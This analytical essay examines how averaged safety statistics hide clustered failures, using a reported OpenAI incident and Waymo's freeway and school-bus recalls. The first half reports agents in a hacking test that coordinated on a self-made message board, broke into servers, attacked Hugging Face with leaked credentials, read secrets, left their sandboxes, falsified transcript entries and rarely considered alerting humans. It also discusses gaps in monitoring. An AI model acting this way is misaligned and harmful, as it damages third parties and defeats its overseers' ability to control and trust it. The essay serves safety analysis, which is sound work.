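On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the Artifactory server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

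On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool flagged network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't say why, but scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability.

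The agents continued for another week. Late on 4 July, they generated so much activity that Artifactory became unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July, found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. They blocked the route the agents had used and brought up a rebuilt server on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

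Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board. They rebuilt the board within about two days of losing it, so the conditions that produced it can't have been very rare in these tests, although OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

### The intrusion

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restarted tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 700 include agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching for login credentials.

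On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server, and 26 minutes later live production credentials were on the board. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

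Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. The fall in activity on 12 July is therefore not evidence that a safeguard worked. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

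OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their sandboxes. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

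### The fleet average and the worst hour

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents launched, so the calculations below assume 30,000 for illustration. On that assumption, 2.3% of agents joined the attack. The share would be 3.5% with 20,000 agents and 0.8% with 90,000.

An average of about six agents joined the attack each hour over the 121 hours from the main board's first message, at about 23:00 on 8 July, to the end of 13 July. In the peak hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July, 100 joined.

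| Agents joining the attack | Average hour | Peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5.8 | 100 |
| Share of all agents launched (30,000 assumed) | 0.02% | 0.33% |
| Share of the 1,200 agents on the board | 0.5% | 8.3% |

The rate in the peak hour was 17 times the average. But even in that hour, only one in 300 launched agents joined, so a worst-window limit on the whole fleet could still have missed the attack. The attack is easier to see among the agents that were in contact with one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

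Message volume would have been a poor early warning. The board received 63,363 messages by the end of 13 July, not counting files, or an average of about 520 an hour. (The investigators' breakdown by category adds up to about 70,000, so the total is uncertain.) In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour, and the rate fell to 255 over the next three hours. Both rates were below the average for the whole period. The busiest hours came on 11 July, when the attack was already under way.

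Averaged over 30,000 agents, the traffic comes to one message per agent every 57 hours. The 53 agents on the board in the first three hours each posted at least seven messages per hour. Most of the dilution comes from including agents that had nothing to do with the board, as with the layers of averaging in the first section.

### OpenAI's March figures

In March 2026, four months before the intrusion, OpenAI published reassuring figures from a system that monitors its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour. According to IT Brief Australia, the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

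If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the rate of moderate alerts was 1 in 20,000. The July agents worked in a different environment, on hacking tasks, with safeguards off and very large reasoning budgets, so the incident doesn't refute the March figures. Those figures may well be accurate for coding work at OpenAI.

Applying the rate to other kinds of work, or pooling the two environments, would be a mistake. If OpenAI had added the 30,000 test runs to the 20 million coding runs, the 700 attackers would have made up 0.0035% of the total, less than the share of coding runs with a moderate alert.

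The monitor could also underrate the severity of group behaviour because it rates one conversation at a time. An agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file has done very little harm by itself. The danger in May was that hundreds of other agents could read the note and answer it. A system that rated each run separately could have correctly given every early message a low score.

### Failures that happen together

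Failures can cluster across agents as well as within a run or a task. Suppose each of $n$ agents fails with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The expected number of failures is $np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance of the number of failures, $N$, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = np(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

A batch of 30,000 agents with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would have 1.5 failures on average. If the agents fail independently, the variance is also about 1.5, and only about one batch in 240,000 has ten or more failures.

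Now suppose 700 agents fail together in one batch out of 467, and none fail in the other 466. The average failure rate is still 1 in 20,000. The correlation between any two agents' failures is only 0.023, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, but the variance in failures per batch is now about 1,050.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when agents fail in groups. If 20 million runs were independent and none failed seriously, a developer could rule out a serious failure rate above 1 in 6.7 million with 95% confidence. But if agents fail together in batches of 30,000, those runs amount to only 667 batches, and the developer could rule out only a failure chance above 0.45% per batch. A disaster that strikes one batch in 467 on average would still have a 24% chance of not appearing in any of them.

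Coding agents that work for different employees on different projects share a model, but they are probably closer to independent than the July agents, which had much more in common. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They also faced the same broken tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board and, relative to their numbers, came up about 47 times as often as the others.

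Many agents had read the paper describing the test and also wrongly concluded that the scoring would reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so they attacked Hugging Face for no gain in score. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. It found an interest in how the scoring worked in 97 of them, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21.

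The failures would have been correlated to some extent even without the message board, because hundreds of agents had the same problem and the same wrong idea about it. The board made the harm worse by making one agent's discovery available to all the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have managed alone. Multiplying a failure rate by an average harm per run would leave this out, because the harm from each run depended on what the other runs were doing.

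The agents did not restrain one another. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Many others recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

One way to detect correlated failure is to count how many different agents show the same forbidden behaviour within an hour. On the new board, 53 agents had posted within three hours, so at least 18 of them first posted within the same hour. An alarm set to go off at ten agents per hour would have done so by about 02:00 on 9 July, roughly 50 hours before agents first took data from Hugging Face.

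That calculation relies on hindsight. It assumes a detector that could recognise the messages, and the investigators had to reconstruct many of the times it uses. The rule would also produce false alarms when agents have an innocent reason to act alike. For example, if a shared tool breaks, hundreds of agents may start looking for a workaround at once.

### How far was averaging to blame?

Neither account shows that OpenAI relied on an average when it let the tests continue. Specific events triggered its alerts: network scanning on 27 June, an outage on 5 July and unusual account activity on 19 July. Staff also identified the message board on 27 June. A shorter averaging window would not have changed their decision, because they already had the relevant facts.

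The larger failures were in monitoring coverage and communication. The monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI used for coding agents did not extend properly to research workloads, so there was no suitable signal to average. One team's observations from May did not reach the people who needed them in July. After the outage, responders treated the break-in mainly as a server flaw. They fixed it and restarted the agents, which still had the same reasons to look for another flaw.

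In one respect, the total number of requests was more useful than any judgement about individual actions. The outage happened because thousands of small requests together overloaded Artifactory, and the response to it was the only one before the intrusion that interrupted the tests. If the agents had broken in the same way with less traffic, OpenAI might not have discovered it then.

The one clear example of a misleading average comes from an analysis OpenAI did after the incident. OpenAI measured how often agents communicated without permission during a training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have seen no change while the model was getting more dangerous. The flat rate can't have misled anyone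 at the time, since nobody had measured it yet, but OpenAI's new monitoring could miss a similar change if it reports only a total.

### What production safeguards would have caught

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the attack. The filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' high-risk output, but they would also have blocked much of the test. OpenAI had turned them off to see what the models could do without them.

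The other safeguards are more relevant because they could in principle operate during a test. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permissions before the agent carries it out. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym with Codex's standing instructions and surrounding software, which could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

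A hundredfold reduction in agents' average tendency to attack doesn't necessarily make a group attack a hundred times less likely. If all 700 attackers would have attacked on their own, the reduction would still leave about seven expected attackers, and a single agent was enough to find and share the 14 credentials. But many of the 700 joined an attack that others had started. If only seven would have started an attack on their own, the expected number of starters falls to 0.07, and the chance of any attack is about 7%. The benefit of the reduction therefore depends on how many agents would act first, which neither account estimates.

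### The monitoring OpenAI has added

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also adding tripwires, sensors on individual machines and a common standard for monitoring its research networks. New escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

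OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it isn't a strong test, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters more as the monitor covers more runs, regardless of how its scores are combined.

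The agents' written reasoning seems to be a good place to look for violations. They were often explicit about what they were doing, and Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning. The record of their actions is less dependable, because agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, all apparently in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, so the two accounts may describe different records. A violation signal based on logged actions alone would still be risky if agents can alter the log.

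OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. On 11 July, the agents were sharing production credentials 26 minutes after they first obtained Hugging Face data. An alert triggered by the breach could have arrived too late to stop the credentials from spreading, so the monitor has to react to earlier signs, such as the message board. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

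Under the new default most relevant to the June decision, staff paged about a severe alert have 30 minutes to prove it false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. If that alert had counted as severe under the new rule, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

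## Waymo's crash rate and its freeway failures

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities. By the company's count, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that injure someone than human drivers would have over the same distance. Despite this low crash rate, the cars were dangerous on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

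### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, matched this benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

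Waymo weights its human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes. The resulting rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

The crash counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, with rates per million miles in brackets.

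| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 (0.67) | 1,024 (3.77) | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 (0.29) | 437 (1.61) | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.01) | 58 (0.21) | 95% fewer |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. That interval doesn't include uncertainty in the 32% correction, but even without the correction the reduction would be 74%. The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so its interval is wider, about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

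The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver probably beats it too. Waymo has studied how well its cars avoid collisions compared with an alert, sober driver, but it can't easily compare their crash rates because nobody records how far such drivers travel.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

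### What a crash rate leaves out

If a car drives dangerously through a work zone without crashing, the trip slightly lowers the crash rate because it adds miles but no crash.

Waymo's crash rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car helped cause them, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. A crash counts once whether it injures one person or five.

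The rate also pools all the software versions that have driven without a human driver. Suppose a faulty update made the cars ten times as likely to injure someone for one week. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so the update would cause about 24 extra injury crashes. During that week the cars would injure people at 1.8 times the human rate, but the long-run reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 80%.

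The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small to compare statistically. The 82% figure is therefore no evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways, and averaging over a shorter window wouldn't change that.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had been driving into freeway work zones since at least April. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction in Phoenix on 11 April, and five that did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Their software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

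Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The fix didn't solve the problem. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV based its order partly on three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November, so either these incidents are different from the three on 9 November or one of the dates is wrong.

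The DMV also cited an incident during a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV's order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five US areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

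On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed with a software update before filing the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents.

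The spring and autumn records contain 24 incidents in 213 days, an average of one every nine days. At least 15 happened on three days, including the seven on 18 May. Cars that run the same software and encounter the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, much as OpenAI's agents did when they faced the same broken tasks. Waymo could probably prevent much of a cluster like this by closing the stretch of road to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters it.

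At 4 million miles a week, 24 incidents come to about one for every 5 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the share of closures that the cars entered is a more useful rate. Waymo's July recall report doesn't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate that share.

The lack of collisions in the autumn is also weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. Eleven independent incidents without a collision would rule out only a risk above about 24% per incident, with 95% confidence.

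Even if these failures had injured people, the published average might have barely changed. If each of the 13 spring entries had injured someone, and Waymo had counted them against the same benchmark, its 82% reduction would have become 81%. A rate restricted to severe harm is much more sensitive to such failures. If all 13 injuries had been serious, the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would have become 72%.

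### Passing stopped school buses

In 2025, Waymo's cars had a different fault that also put particular people at risk. US drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

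The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about the incident, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's engineers found the cause, also in October, while analysing an increase in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

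Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving in the city when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

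The crash rate could not have revealed this fault, since the cars hit nobody. Waymo found it by tracking how often its cars committed one specific dangerous violation, passing stopped school buses.

### When US law requires a recall

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles when it decides in good faith that they have a defect related to safety. The Act defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. This test applies to the defect, so a low crash rate across the fleet does not exempt a manufacturer from a recall.

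A recall doesn't require an injury, as the school-bus case shows. It also doesn't always take cars off the road, because Waymo can often send them new software. In May 2026, for example, the company recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

Failure rates can still matter. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a defect means a significant number of failures in normal use. The court said relevant considerations included the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. Because the comparison is between similar parts, good performance elsewhere in the vehicle cannot offset the failures. Waymo's Safety Board made a similar comparison when it reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses,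 but it still decided on a recall.

The recall standard therefore differs from a pointwise limit, because one failure does not automatically require a recall. It also differs from an average over all driving, because millions of safe miles on other roads do not offset a recurring failure.

### Does a better average excuse a known danger?

Safety engineers such as Philip Koopman, who specialises in automated vehicles, argue that a low average crash rate does not excuse dangerous mistakes. We don't excuse a human driver for passing a stopped school bus just because they had no crashes in the previous ten years. A company has even less excuse once it knows its software repeats a dangerous mistake, because it can restrict where or when the cars drive until it has a fix.

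An average also hides who bears the risk. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries among people in cars and causes five among road workers. Total injuries fall by 95, but the workers are worse off. They did not agree to the exchange, and some may never ride in a driverless car.

The reply is that taking safer cars off the road also injures people, even though nobody can name them in advance. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's figures imply about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. The company estimates that it prevents a serious-injury crash about every eight days. The school-bus fault lasted about nine weeks and injured nobody. If Waymo had withdrawn every car for that time and human drivers had covered the same distance, there would have been about 110 more injury crashes, roughly seven of them serious.

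Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to argue against waiting for perfect technology. RAND found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but Austin and California asked for much less. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during school travel times. Based on Waymo's figures for the city, pausing that service for nine weeks and replacing it with human drivers would lead to about 1.2 more injury crashes. A pause that also prevented 19 illegal passes would reduce injury crashes overall only if each pass had more than about a 6% chance of injuring a child.

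The break-even point for serious injuries is much lower, at about 0.4% of passes (one in 250), because serious crashes are a small share of the total. The calculation also assumes that the human drivers would never pass a school bus illegally. If they did so as often as the faulty cars, the pause would not protect anyone.

The same calculation isn't possible for freeways because Waymo hasn't published a comparison with human drivers there. Some passengers may switch to human-driven cars, which could be safer or more dangerous than a Waymo on the same freeway. Others may stay in a Waymo that takes surface streets, which have more intersections, but Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers.

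To settle the factual part of the dispute, Waymo and the DMV would need to know:

- the injury-crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same freeways
- how often each enters a closed lane, per closure encountered
- how likely an entry is to injure a worker, and how badly
- how passengers travel while the ban lasts

Those numbers might show that Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall but more dangerous to road workers. Koopman's side could still support the ban, since the workers would face more danger so that everyone else could be safer, while people who care only about total harm would oppose it. A working fix would remove the conflict, but Waymo's June fix had failed by the autumn. Until the company has a better fix, the case for the freeway ban is stronger, because the ban still lets the cars drive on the surface streets where they have a good record.
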